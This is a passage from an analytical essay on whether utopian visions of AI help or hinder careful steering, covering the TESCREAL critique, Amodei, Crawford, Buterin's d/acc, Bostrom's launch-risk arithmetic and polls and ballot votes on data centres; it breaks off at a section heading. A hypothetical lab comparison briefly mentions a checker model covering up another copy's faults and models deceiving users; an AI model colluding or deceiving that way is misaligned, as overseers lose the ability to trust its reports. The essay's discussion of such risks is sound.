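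The same people may therefore have hastened both the danger and the precautions. Metz and colleagues point out that those who say they are most worried about AI are among the most determined to build it, because each group believed it would be more careful than the others. It is hard to say whether this made the world safer. If precautions take much longer to develop than capabilities, as Legg expected, a few years' delay might have been worth more than the safety research these companies did, but the delay would have been worth less if that research required powerful models.

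### The TESCREAL critique and Becker's book

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the best-known case against these movements, which they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism began in nineteenth-century Russia with hopes of resurrecting the dead and settling space. In *TESCREAL*, Torres treats the seven as a single movement and as the source of the race to build AGI at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

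Their 2024 paper makes a historical argument and a technical one. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the values behind AGI to Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the technical argument, which is that AGI has no defined use. Engineers test a bridge for known loads and researchers test a drug for a known disease, but nobody can list the conditions under which a machine meant to do everything has to work.

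In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as though they held them all. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delaying it kills people. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy. Brennan accepts that the groups share premises outsiders may not notice, such as the belief that the future will soon become very strange. But a historian who treated them as one movement because of these premises would miss their disagreements, just as one who merged Democrats and Republicans because both believe in elections could not explain who won.

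Even around the Singularity Institute, people disagreed deeply. Ben Goertzel, its director of research until 2010, rejected what he called its "Scary Idea", that an AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its designers had proved it safe. He wrote that he had never found a clear argument for this. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why his charity evaluator would not recommend donating to the institute, and argued that its case skipped important steps. He later took a seat on OpenAI's board and then joined Anthropic, so he came to share much of the institute's concern despite disagreeing with its reasoning.

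A movement's eugenicist ancestry is a weak argument against it by itself. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, and few people reject their methods for that reason. Ancestry matters more where the old values survive. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* influenced both Musk and Altman, apologised in 2023 for a racist message he had sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. One man's message is not enough to condemn seven movements, but it gave critics some reason to ask what else their members believed.

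The technical argument is stronger and does not depend on the field's utopian origins. Companies now test models for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons. These tests cannot cover every use, but neither can tests of computers or electricity, and people made those safer mostly by regulating particular uses. That precedent is less reassuring if an AI system can act on its own.

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation", which holds that if people align AI and avoid disaster, technology will solve every other problem. He traces the idea through Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book made the singularity famous. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) lists early text recognition and devices for blind people among Kurzweil's inventions. Becker objects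 that physical limits rule out much of what these men promise, including endless growth in space, and that the promises distract people from political choices.

Farrell admires the book but concedes it is possible that without such visions "the initial breakthroughs would never have happened." Judging by the evidence about Hinton, that gives the visions too much credit. Farrell also doubted in June 2025 that current methods would lead to self-improving AI any time soon. That doubt looks weaker now that AI does a growing share of AI research, but this has little bearing on Becker's deeper objections to the ideas that people could live forever and that resources from distant galaxies could sustain economic growth.

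### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The most obvious difference is that AI already works. O'Neill's followers never had a colony, and Drexler never had an assembler, but by December 2026 AI models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The lessons of nanotechnology and cryonics are weaker here, because doubts about feasibility explain most of what happened to those movements. The railways offer a stronger lesson, which is that once a technology works and is profitable, it will probably spread with or without its advocates. They are more likely to influence its timing, its design and the rules around it. One Laptop per Child also remains relevant, because its laptops worked but did little to improve children's learning.

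Today's advocates also own the technology. Howard Scott and the L5 Society had to persuade other people to act, whereas Altman and Amodei can decide what to train and when to release it. This makes the Pereire brothers, who built railways and banks without waiting for the rest of the Saint-Simonian programme, a more relevant precedent. The many utopians who failed are a less reassuring one, because most of them never controlled what they promoted. Owners still face constraints, however. The Pereires lost their bank when its money ran out, and OpenAI's board could not stop Altman from returning as chief executive after it fired him.

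Private capital on this scale is new for a utopian movement. The Singularity Institute celebrated when Thiel matched $100,000 in donations. By late 2023, Amazon and Google had agreed to invest $6 billion in Anthropic, and investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion; both companies are now worth many times those amounts. Drexler needed a government committee to take him seriously and AI's believers did not, so the history of nanotechnology funding is a poor guide to the funding of AI. But the danger of co-optation is greater for AI, because investors who have put in billions expect a product, whatever the founders wrote in their charter. DeepMind had meant to stay independent and OpenAI had meant to stay non-profit, but both gave up those plans because they needed money and computers.

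States compete over AI much as they competed over the atom. In July 2026 Kimi K3, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, topped a popular coding benchmark, though the best American models still led on broader measures, according to *FP! Week In Review #41*. Hassabis described the environment to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) as the "most ferocious" in history and called for "smart regulation" quick enough to keep up. This rivalry strengthens the case that AI would have arrived anyway, since governments now have their own reasons to want it. It also weakens the lesson of the Moon Treaty, that a small group can block a rule it dislikes and lose little by waiting, because nobody was about to mine the Moon. A country that blocks a treaty on AI, or signs one that its rivals ignore, may face the consequences within a few years.

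Progress is also much faster. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that company leaders, using the Extropians' word, believed the singularity was beginning. They have an interest in saying so, but their models are improving quickly. Past societies often corrected their mistakes slowly. The United States took just over twenty years to separate the promotion of atomic power from its regulation, from the law of 1954 to the opening of the new regulator in 1975. Twenty years before the Axios report, the Singularity Institute was a small charity that had just held its first Summit. The earlier cases are therefore a poor guide to how long people will have to fix a bad rule or design. This makes their evidence that early choices were hard to undo more important.

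## The argument that utopian framing helps careful steering

If early choices about AI are hard to undo, the people making them need some idea of what they want. The case for utopian framing starts there. *Utopian framing* means presenting a technology mainly through the ideal future its supporters expect from it. *Careful steering* means deliberately choosing the technology's direction, pace and safeguards, with room to stop or correct. The two seem to conflict, since anybody who expects paradise has a reason to hurry. But there is a reasonable argument that the first helps the second:

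1. Steering needs a destination, and avoiding harm does not supply one.
2. A vivid shared goal recruits talented people and coordinates them even if they have no common employer.
3. People who take distant possibilities seriously notice distant dangers early.
4. People accept restraint more readily when they can see what it protects.

So a society whose technologists publish a detailed picture of a very good future will probably steer more carefully than one whose technologists only list dangers. The premises are independent, so someone who rejects two of them can still accept a weaker version of the conclusion.

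### Why avoiding harm may not be enough

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the case for describing a good future to aim for in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He gives four reasons why he had avoided such writing for years. He thought market forces would deliver most of AI's benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. He did not want to sound like a propagandist for his own company. He disliked hearing AI leaders talk like prophets. He also thought that talk of uploaded minds and space travel put most people off and carried unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable.

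He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people needed an inspiring vision and "not just a plan to fight fires". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he later added that accelerationists and safety advocates had both, oddly, failed to give people something to fight for.

The point about markets is awkward for Amodei's own essay. If companies will cure diseases for profit, describing the cures changes little. Describing a goal should matter more when no market will deliver it, as with fairer courts or a way for people to live once machines do most paid work. Amodei is less sure about these subjects. He calls his political ideas vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian", and thinks nobody has yet imagined the new economy well.

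Suppose a health service can introduce AI doctors in two ways. In one, the AI makes the diagnosis and a nurse carries out its instructions. In the other, it advises a doctor and a patient, who can both overrule it. If tests find the two equally safe, a rule against harm gives no reason to prefer either. Losing control of one's treatment may itself be a harm, but then "harm" includes missing something good, and nobody can recognise that kind of harm without a picture of good treatment.

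In the free software movement, for example, Richard Stallman wrote the GNU licence because he had a picture of what users should be free to do. A programmer who only wanted to avoid bad software would have tested programs for faults instead.

The best evidence against the premise comes from Jason Crawford, who himself campaigns for a hopeful view of technology. In the 1890s American fire insurers discovered that faulty wiring was burning down buildings they had thought safe. As Crawford recounts in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, they paid for a testing organisation, Underwriters' Laboratories. Its staff bent wires, soaked them in water and found that a ten-cent toaster caught fire within six minutes. By 1923 they had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance. They did this to prevent fires, and did not need a vision of an electrical future to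 do it.

But the insurers could let buyers decide what a toaster was for. Many choices about AI are similar, and a liberal might say people should choose their own goals while the state prevents harm. That works less well for choices nobody can make alone, such as who should control the most powerful systems, and the premise is most convincing for these.

### Recruiting people who have no common employer

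Crawford gives the most wholehearted defence of a shared goal. He finished serialising *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* online in October 2025 and announced that December that MIT Press would publish a revised version. "Techno-humanism" is his name for the view that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being, rather than in themselves.

In *Progress is a grand project for humanity*, Crawford argues that prudence and charity make people better but "do not inspire or invigorate". He offers progress as a replacement for the heroic purpose people once found in war or on the frontier. Its heroes are scientists, inventors and founders, and he tells them they are responsible for developing technology safely.

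His practical programme, which Crawford sets out in *A playbook for the next century of progress*, has three parts:

- **Law.** He wants rules about results instead of long procedures. His main example is an American law, NEPA, that makes federal agencies describe a project's effects on the environment. In the early days these statements ran to less than ten pages. They now average several hundred and take almost five years, and they have held up even offshore wind farms.
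- **Research.** He wants more funders and more kinds of laboratory, including some that give scientists secure money for many years.
- **Culture.** He wants schools to teach the history of technology, and novelists and film-makers to imagine futures worth building.

Crawford's grand project is better at recruiting people than at coordinating them. He tells builders that their quest is noble whether they are curing cancer or making virtual reality games, which gives game developers no reason to switch to cancer research. The legal reforms are more specific, but the kind of rule he prefers, such as a limit on carbon monoxide from cars, restricts harm, so the reforms support the case for clear targets more than the case for utopias.

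The Saint-Simonians are better evidence for the premise, since former members kept working on the same projects after their organisation broke up. Nanotechnology is evidence against it, because Eric Drexler's vision attracted programmers but put off many of the chemists he needed. The founders of the AI companies shared much the same goal but still became rivals.

One reply is that a shared goal coordinates people best if each person's success helps the others. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed such a goal in an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restates it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Some technologies, such as engineered viruses, mainly help attackers, while others, such as vaccines, mainly help defenders. Buterin wants people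 to speed up the defensive ones without giving any central authority control over the rest.

Suppose that each person who catches a new virus infects three others. One company sells air filters that prevent half of the infections. Another, which has never heard of the first, sells quick tests that prevent 40 per cent of those that remain. Each patient now infects:

**3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others**

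Because that figure is below one, the outbreak shrinks. The filters alone would have left it at 1.5 and the tests alone at 1.8, so neither product would have been enough by itself. The companies did not have to coordinate, beyond both choosing to work on defence.

Some evidence suggests that the idea draws people into the work. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, advertised a start-up programme for defensive technologies. The programme offered founders twelve weeks of living expenses in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. Some of those founders might have started similar companies anyway.

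Critics doubt that defence is a clear enough goal. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* denies that "an" offence-defence balance exists. It also points out that people usually make technologies safer by releasing early versions and learning from the results, which they can hardly do with something that might cause a catastrophe. A superintelligence could be dangerous enough to leave no second chance. Buterin partly allows for this in his 2025 essay, which considers an emergency brake that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

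### Noticing distant dangers

Optimists about a technology may notice dangers that others miss, because people who doubt that a machine will ever work have little reason to ask what it would do if it did. The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* argues that fears about AI stayed marginal for years because most people were too pessimistic to believe AI would work.

The histories contain clear examples. The Foresight Institute wrote safety guidelines for replicators that nobody could yet build, and the Singularity Institute began by trying to create a superintelligence but later made the dangers of superintelligence its main concern. More recently, the group behind *AI 2027*, an essay about those dangers, has sought to slow superintelligence because it thinks superintelligence is close. In July 2026 the group published a plan to spread development over "maybe a decade or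 so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The optimists before the First World War are the main case against the premise. Crawford quotes the president of Stanford, David Starr Jordan, who reportedly said that future war was impossible because nations could not afford it. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie declared in 1913 that war was certain to end soon, and he was still confident in January 1914. Both men took the distant possibility of an end to war seriously but failed to see the danger a few months away.

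Unlike the worried AI researchers, earlier techno-utopians thought the good outcome would come by itself. Norman Angell was more careful. He argued in 1910 that conquest was no longer profitable, so lasting peace was possible, but he did not claim it was near. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, similarly treats safety as something people have to supply. Optimists of this kind have a reason to look for threats, because they think their hopes could fail.

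Believers may also see threats that never arrive. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* describes a "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that whatever people can imagine technology doing is almost within reach. This bias presumably applies to dangers as well as benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's early fear of a nanotechnology war is one example. Anybody who credits believers with early warnings should count their false alarms too. Early warnings also don't require utopian belief, since Norbert Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purposes long before these movements existed.

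People can also agree that a danger exists but disagree about how to respond. Crawford calls his approach "solutionism", which means admitting problems and setting out to solve them. A commenter on *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* replied that if safe AI is possible but very hard to build, the solution might be to halt progress until somebody knows how to build it.

### Accepting restraint

The history of smog in Los Angeles offers some support for the last premise. In the 1940s, residents called the smog a "daily horror". In 1954 Eugene Houdry, an engineer who had earlier improved oil refining, told an audience that cars were the worst source of it and demonstrated a small device that cleaned exhaust with platinum. He said he was confident people could get rid of the smog if they wanted to. Strict laws followed in the 1960s, and carmakers began fitting catalytic converters as standard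 in 1975. By the early 1980s, Crawford reports, emissions of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel were 96 per cent below their 1960s levels. The converters used expensive metals, but people could see the sky that the rules protected. They could also see and smell the smog, so they may have accepted the rules because of the harm rather than any hopeful picture.

The L5 Society's campaign against the Moon Treaty is strong evidence against this argument. Few groups have had a more vivid picture of the future, and its members fought the treaty's restraints because they threatened that future. Andreessen opposes delays to AI for the same reason.

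A defender can reply that the treaty did not protect anything the L5 members wanted. This reply saves the premise by narrowing it. People may accept a restraint if they think it protects the future they hope for, but the same hope gives them a reason to resist every other restraint. Their support for a particular rule then depends largely on whether someone can show them how it helps.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a hopeful picture of AI changes support for safeguards. The closest experiment is about climate change. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) studied 1,654 people, some of whom read a letter written as if by a future person or a future child. These readers felt more positive than a control group about a future in which people had acted on climate change, and such feelings were linked to support for climate policy. But they also thought that future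 less likely, by 0.42 points for the future person's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Expectations were strongly linked to support too, so a letter that makes a good future more attractive but less believable may achieve little. The researchers randomly assigned the letters but not the feelings, so feelings and support may be linked only because people who already supported climate policy liked the good future more.

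Researchers have asked related questions about AI:

- *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine that their company's largest model had experiences of its own. Support for the project depended strongly on what they had read about safeguards. But the premise needs the reverse effect, in which hope for a technology changes support for safeguards.
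- *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI. It does not include hope among the possible causes.
- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to choose between pairs of proposed rules, some meant to protect them from harm and others to promote innovation. Neither purpose comes with a picture of the future.

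A better test would have four groups. The first would read about a good future with AI, the second about dangers, and the third about something unrelated. The fourth would read about the good future and also learn how a particular safeguard protects it. All four would then say whether they accepted the safeguard given a stated drawback, such as waiting a year longer for new medicines. If only the fourth group accepted the delay more readily, that would suggest hope helps only when people are told how the safeguard protects the future they hope for.

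### Two laboratories

Two hypothetical AI laboratories, North and South, have equally skilled staff and identical safety rules. Neither may release a model that helps people make weapons, and both must test whether their models deceive users. South also has a detailed description of the world it hopes for in 2040. That world resembles the one in Crawford's *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, where humanity becomes a board of directors for the economy. AI systems do most of the work, while people set goals, question advice, audit results and replace systems that serve them badly.

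If each laboratory finds that its new model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, both will hold the model back because their rules require it. They are more likely to differ where the rules leave them a choice.

| Decision | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| How should a tutor handle homework? | It does the work if pupils ask, because they like that | It makes pupils try first, because they will one day have to judge an AI's work |
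| Which model should check the main model's work? | A copy of the same model, which is cheapest | A rival's model, because a copy may share the same faults or cover them up |
| What should an AI agent do with a dangerous order? | Refuse it | Refuse it and report it to a person |
| What should managers measure? | Accidents, customers and revenue | Those, and how often people overrule the AI's advice |

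Customers and investors set North's direction through what they pay for, although nobody at the company wrote that direction down. This is probably the best reason to think that a picture of the future matters, since a company without one is still not neutral.

But North could adopt every one of South's decisions as a new rule, without any picture of 2040. South's description therefore helps mainly in situations no rule covers, and only if managers will give up some revenue for it. Changing what they measure would cost little, but they might lose a school contract over a tutor that refuses to do homework.

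What the picture shows also matters. If South hoped for a world where machines kept people comfortable and made all their decisions, it could follow the same safety rules and still build a worse tutor than North's. The thought experiment makes it plausible that a detailed picture changes decisions. Whether the decisions improve depends on who chose the picture and whether anyone can change it.

Real laboratories have begun to write such descriptions. Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* launched a blog for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which asks how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency alongside very powerful AI. The posts give their authors' views and do not bind the company, so they are not yet like South's description, which affects what the laboratory builds.

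### Visions that could turn out to be wrong

A vision is *checkable* if it describes results clearly enough, with a date or a starting point, that people could tell if it was wrong. Amodei's forecast for medicine largely meets this standard. He lists the abilities that would count as "powerful AI" and expects biology to advance about ten times faster than usual once it arrives, making 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in 5 to 10 years.

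He also writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. A century at that pace would leave this share of today's rate:

**0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13**

At the usual pace of about 2 per cent a year, cancer death rates would fall by 87 per cent in a century. Amodei thinks a fall of 95 per cent or more is possible, but at that pace it would take about 148 years. Progress against cancer would have to speed up more than tenfold, or the old trend would have to steepen. Because his forecast includes a figure, readers can work this out before any of the new drugs exist.

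Later results could also count against his prediction. If progress speeds up tenfold, the death rate should be about 64 per cent lower five years after powerful AI arrives. A fall of only 10 per cent, which would have happened anyway, would cast doubt on the speed-up. He could reply that new drugs take time to reach patients, and that he was describing a world where everything goes right. People could also disagree about when the five years began, since AI models can already do some of the things on his list, such as proving unsolved theorems. But he invites experts in several fields to write a better version, which makes the vision easier to revise.

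By contrast, Crawford's grand project continues until people "use up the last joule of free energy in the universe", so nothing that happens in anyone's lifetime could count against it. Fiction is also hard to check, but it can help readers notice what they want or dislike, even if it predicts nothing. *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, pairs a lecture on AI's success with a story about a good singularity. Crawford prefers stories about a "protopia" to stories about a flawless utopia. A protopia keeps improving but still has conflicts and villains.

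A utopian vision can help people steer only if its predictions can be checked and people are willing to change the vision when those predictions fail. The technocrats forecast that the price system would collapse in 1937. When it didn't, the movement still kept the plan that relied on the forecast.

The argument for utopian framing therefore supports checkable visions much better than uncheckable ones. People can't steer towards a goal unless they can tell whether they are getting closer. Those who think nothing could prove them wrong are also bad at noticing danger, as Carnegie was in 1914. People can still join a movement and make sacrifices for an uncheckable vision. They may even do so more readily, because bad news does not discourage them, but they also don't see bad news as a reason to stop.

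A laboratory that wanted to use its vision for careful steering could publish the results that would make it change course and a date for checking them. South's managers, for example, could promise to redesign their advice system if, after two years, users hardly ever overruled it when it was wrong.

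## The argument that utopian framing hinders careful steering

A laboratory will set a date for checking its vision only if its managers accept that the vision might be wrong. Critics of utopian framing think it makes people less willing to accept that. Their case has five premises:

1. People who call a future inevitable hide the choices that lead to it.
2. If the promised benefit is enormous, almost any risk looks worth taking.
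3. Distant futures draw attention away from harms that people suffer now.
4. Broken promises use up public trust.
5. People who define the future gain authority to govern it.

If the premises are true, a society whose technologists talk mainly about an ideal future will steer less carefully. Each premise separately supports the conclusion, so critics could be wrong about one or two and still have a case.

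### Inevitability and choice

"AI will replace most teachers" and "school boards will replace most teachers with AI" predict the same outcome, but a parent can learn whom to vote against only from the second. Critics think AI executives usually make the first kind of statement, which leaves out who makes the decision.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tested this on 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025. He listed 19 leading executives and investors in AI and kept the seven who had written most on the subject, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He chose two texts by each and labelled individual sentences, using one label for belief in a better or even utopian future and another for claims that technology drives progress.

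The labels also produce a score for each text. In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the engine of progress and four that put too much weight on efficiency, or three and two per thousand words. Sentences about the engine of progress count double:

**(3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8**

He adds points for dismissing concerns and subtracts them for admitting risks or proposing remedies other than technology. The scores ranged from Andreessen's two essays, which were almost entirely one-sided, to a speech by Amodei on safety policy, which scored strongly in the opposite direction. Five of the seven writers put more faith in technology over time.

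Ten of the 14 texts contained both utopian claims and claims that technology drives progress. The second label covers anyone who treats technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" cause of progress, so those ten texts did not necessarily call utopia inevitable. A historian who credited vaccines with most of the fall in child deaths would fit the label without believing that anything was inevitable. The sample is also small and mostly American, and Pérez-Urbina does not claim to have measured the texts' effect on readers.

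His results also give a reason to doubt the premise. He classes Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign" techno-optimism, because Amodei has very high hopes but explicitly denies that technology will bring progress by itself. So a writer can describe a near-utopia and still show that reaching it depends on people's choices.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, instead finds a claim about historical destiny in the same essay, where Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Pérez-Urbina's reading seems fairer, since Amodei denies inevitability in that sentence and elsewhere describes democracy as something people will have to fight for. Barkett is more convincing about Altman, who summed up the history of modern AI in three words, "deep learning worked". This summary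 leaves out years of decisions by particular companies about what to fund and build.

AI may be inevitable and still leave governments with choices, as railways did. The French state planned its railways far more than the British state did. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which all presented AI as inevitable, although the four governments went on to follow different paths. Talk of inevitability evidently does not stop governments from making choices, but it may keep the public from noticing them.

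### Between superintelligence and the status quo

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) try to take AI's potential seriously without treating its effects as settled. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* places opinions on a chart with two axes. One is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society. The other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as laws, professional habits and slow organisations, that stand between capable AI and changes in society.

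Kapoor and his colleagues take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously. They attribute technological determinism to many AI chief executives, their term for the view that overlooks the bottlenecks and expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Other people see only the bottlenecks, treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They want to reform institutions, and to make society better at withstanding AI's harms instead of relying mainly on well-behaved models.

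Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Determinists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, while defenders of the status quo reply that clinical trials take years, however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but go on to ask the practical question of whether regulators could safely speed up testing, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

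A determinist could object that a machine much more intelligent than people would find ways around slow institutions or persuade them to hurry. The evidence does not yet settle this. Kapoor and colleagues report that when they had leading AI agents write research papers on open-ended problems, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers, but such results quickly go out of date. Their position doesn't depend on the agents staying weak, though. Even if AI designed a perfect drug, somebody would have to decide how much testing to require, who should get it first and who should pay.

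### When the promised benefit is enormous

The premise about risk rests on simple arithmetic. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that the average person now alive has 40 years left. He supposes that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07 per cent of healthy people of that age die each year, so people would live for another 1,400 years or so on average. If there is a probability x that launching the machine kills everybody at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

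**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 0.97**

On these assumptions, a launch with a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone would still lengthen the average life. This result depends almost entirely on how long a life the machine is expected to provide. If it could add only 20 years, making 60 in all, the break-even risk would fall to 33 per cent, while a promise of 14,000 years would raise it to 99.7 per cent. A promoter can therefore justify a more dangerous launch by promising more, and nobody can check the promise beforehand.

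Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, where a patient might sensibly accept bad odds. But the patient consents only for himself, and a launch would also risk the lives of people who had refused. Bostrom also accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, so his later calculations give extra years less value as a life gets longer.

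The formula also compares launching now with never launching, and so leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the risk today is 20 per cent and five years of safety research would cut it to 5 per cent. About 12 per cent of people would die of other causes during those five years. The chance that someone alive today reaches the long life is then:

**Launch now: 0.80. Wait five years: 0.88 × 0.95 ≈ 0.84**

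Waiting is better. If the research cut the risk only to 15 per cent, though, the chance after waiting would be 0.88 × 0.85 ≈ 0.75, and launching now would be better. The 1,400 years would multiply both sides of the comparison, so promising more years hardly changes the answer. The answer depends on how fast the risk falls and how many people die in the meantime.

In Bostrom's models, the best course is usually to hurry towards a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best course is never to launch. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

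### The same premise can favour caution

The 2026 paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) started from an even larger promise and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

Nick Bostrom estimated that our region of the universe, the Virgo Supercluster, has about 10¹³ stars, and that each might support 10¹⁰ people, or 10²³ people in total at any one time. Every second of delay in settling those stars therefore means that more than ten trillion possible lives are lost. If those lives would be worth living, someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

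Bostrom then pointed out that extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay loses only a small part of them. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could flourish for one billion, then one percentage point of extra chance of getting there is worth:

**0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years of delay**

No delay people could realistically cause would last nearly that long. Bostrom concluded that anyone who counts possible future people equally should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict.

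So whether an enormous promise favours recklessness depends on whose interests count. In 2003, Bostrom wrote that someone who cares mainly about existing people should give more weight to speed, because those people will die if the technology comes too late. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* develops that view without retracting the earlier paper. In the online version, he explains that he had also planned to analyse the timing for future generations, but left that for later work that "might never get done".

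Critics can still say that promoters of AI rarely present the calculation that favours caution. But a promoter who leaves out the deaths that haste could cause, as Andreessen does, could also leave them out when promising only a modest benefit.

### Do distant futures distract people?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public should judge such risks, quotes the editorial to dispute it. The editors were worried about visions of disaster, but if their reasoning is right, it should also apply to visions of paradise, since both are about the distant future.

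In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

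Readers of the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become consistently less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

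This is good evidence against a simple form of the premise, that people who worry about the distant future stop worrying about today. But the published results concern headlines about catastrophe, not benefits, so they do not show whether good news distracts people. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so another researcher could check.

The experiments also could not detect competition for money or time. A participant can rate both worries eight out of ten, but a regulator with 50 inspectors who assigns 40 to test whether AI systems help with biological weapons has ten left to check hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

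There is less evidence on institutions, but it does not favour the premise either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument step by step and finds it largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate harms has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. However, both could have grown because ChatGPT drew more attention to AI, and concern about immediate harms might have grown faster if it had not had to compete with talk of extinction.

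### Public trust and the data centre votes

The polls on atomic power showed little sign that the promise of nearly free electricity had destroyed trust. AI is harder to judge because most of its grand promises have not yet had time to fail. Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent the following summer, and was 50 per cent in 2025. Most of the rise came within a year of ChatGPT's release. People may have been reacting to the technology itself, to warnings about it or to fear for their jobs, but they could hardly have been reacting to the failure of promises such as a cure for cancer.

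The strongest recent sign of public hostility came on 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centre construction. Only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to Bloomberg. Democrats who had promised to rein in data centres also won races for Congress and governor, as Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* reported, though voters had many other reasons to choose them.

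The reasons reporters recorded for these results were mostly local, so the results are not a verdict on the promises of AI companies. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. Only the last of these is plainly about AI. A voter could agree with *Machines of Loving Grace* and still oppose a noisy data centre nearby that uses the town's water.

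The towns are not a fair sample of the country either, because opponents usually have to organise before a measure reaches the ballot.

A survey could separate the two explanations. Researchers would describe the same proposed building to everyone, with the same noise and demand for power and water, but tell half of the participants that it was for training AI and the other half that it was for storing hospital records. If both halves opposed it equally, distrust of AI would explain very little of the opposition. To test the effect of broken promises, the researchers could remind some people in each half of an AI company's failed prediction. Until somebody runs such a test, the votes show that Americans object to data centres near their homes, but not that utopian promises made them object.

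Local promises may matter more. If a company promises a town 500 jobs and provides 50, residents can see that it broke its word. But a warehouse company might do the same, so the fault would lie in ordinary overselling, not utopian framing.

### Who gains authority from describing the future?

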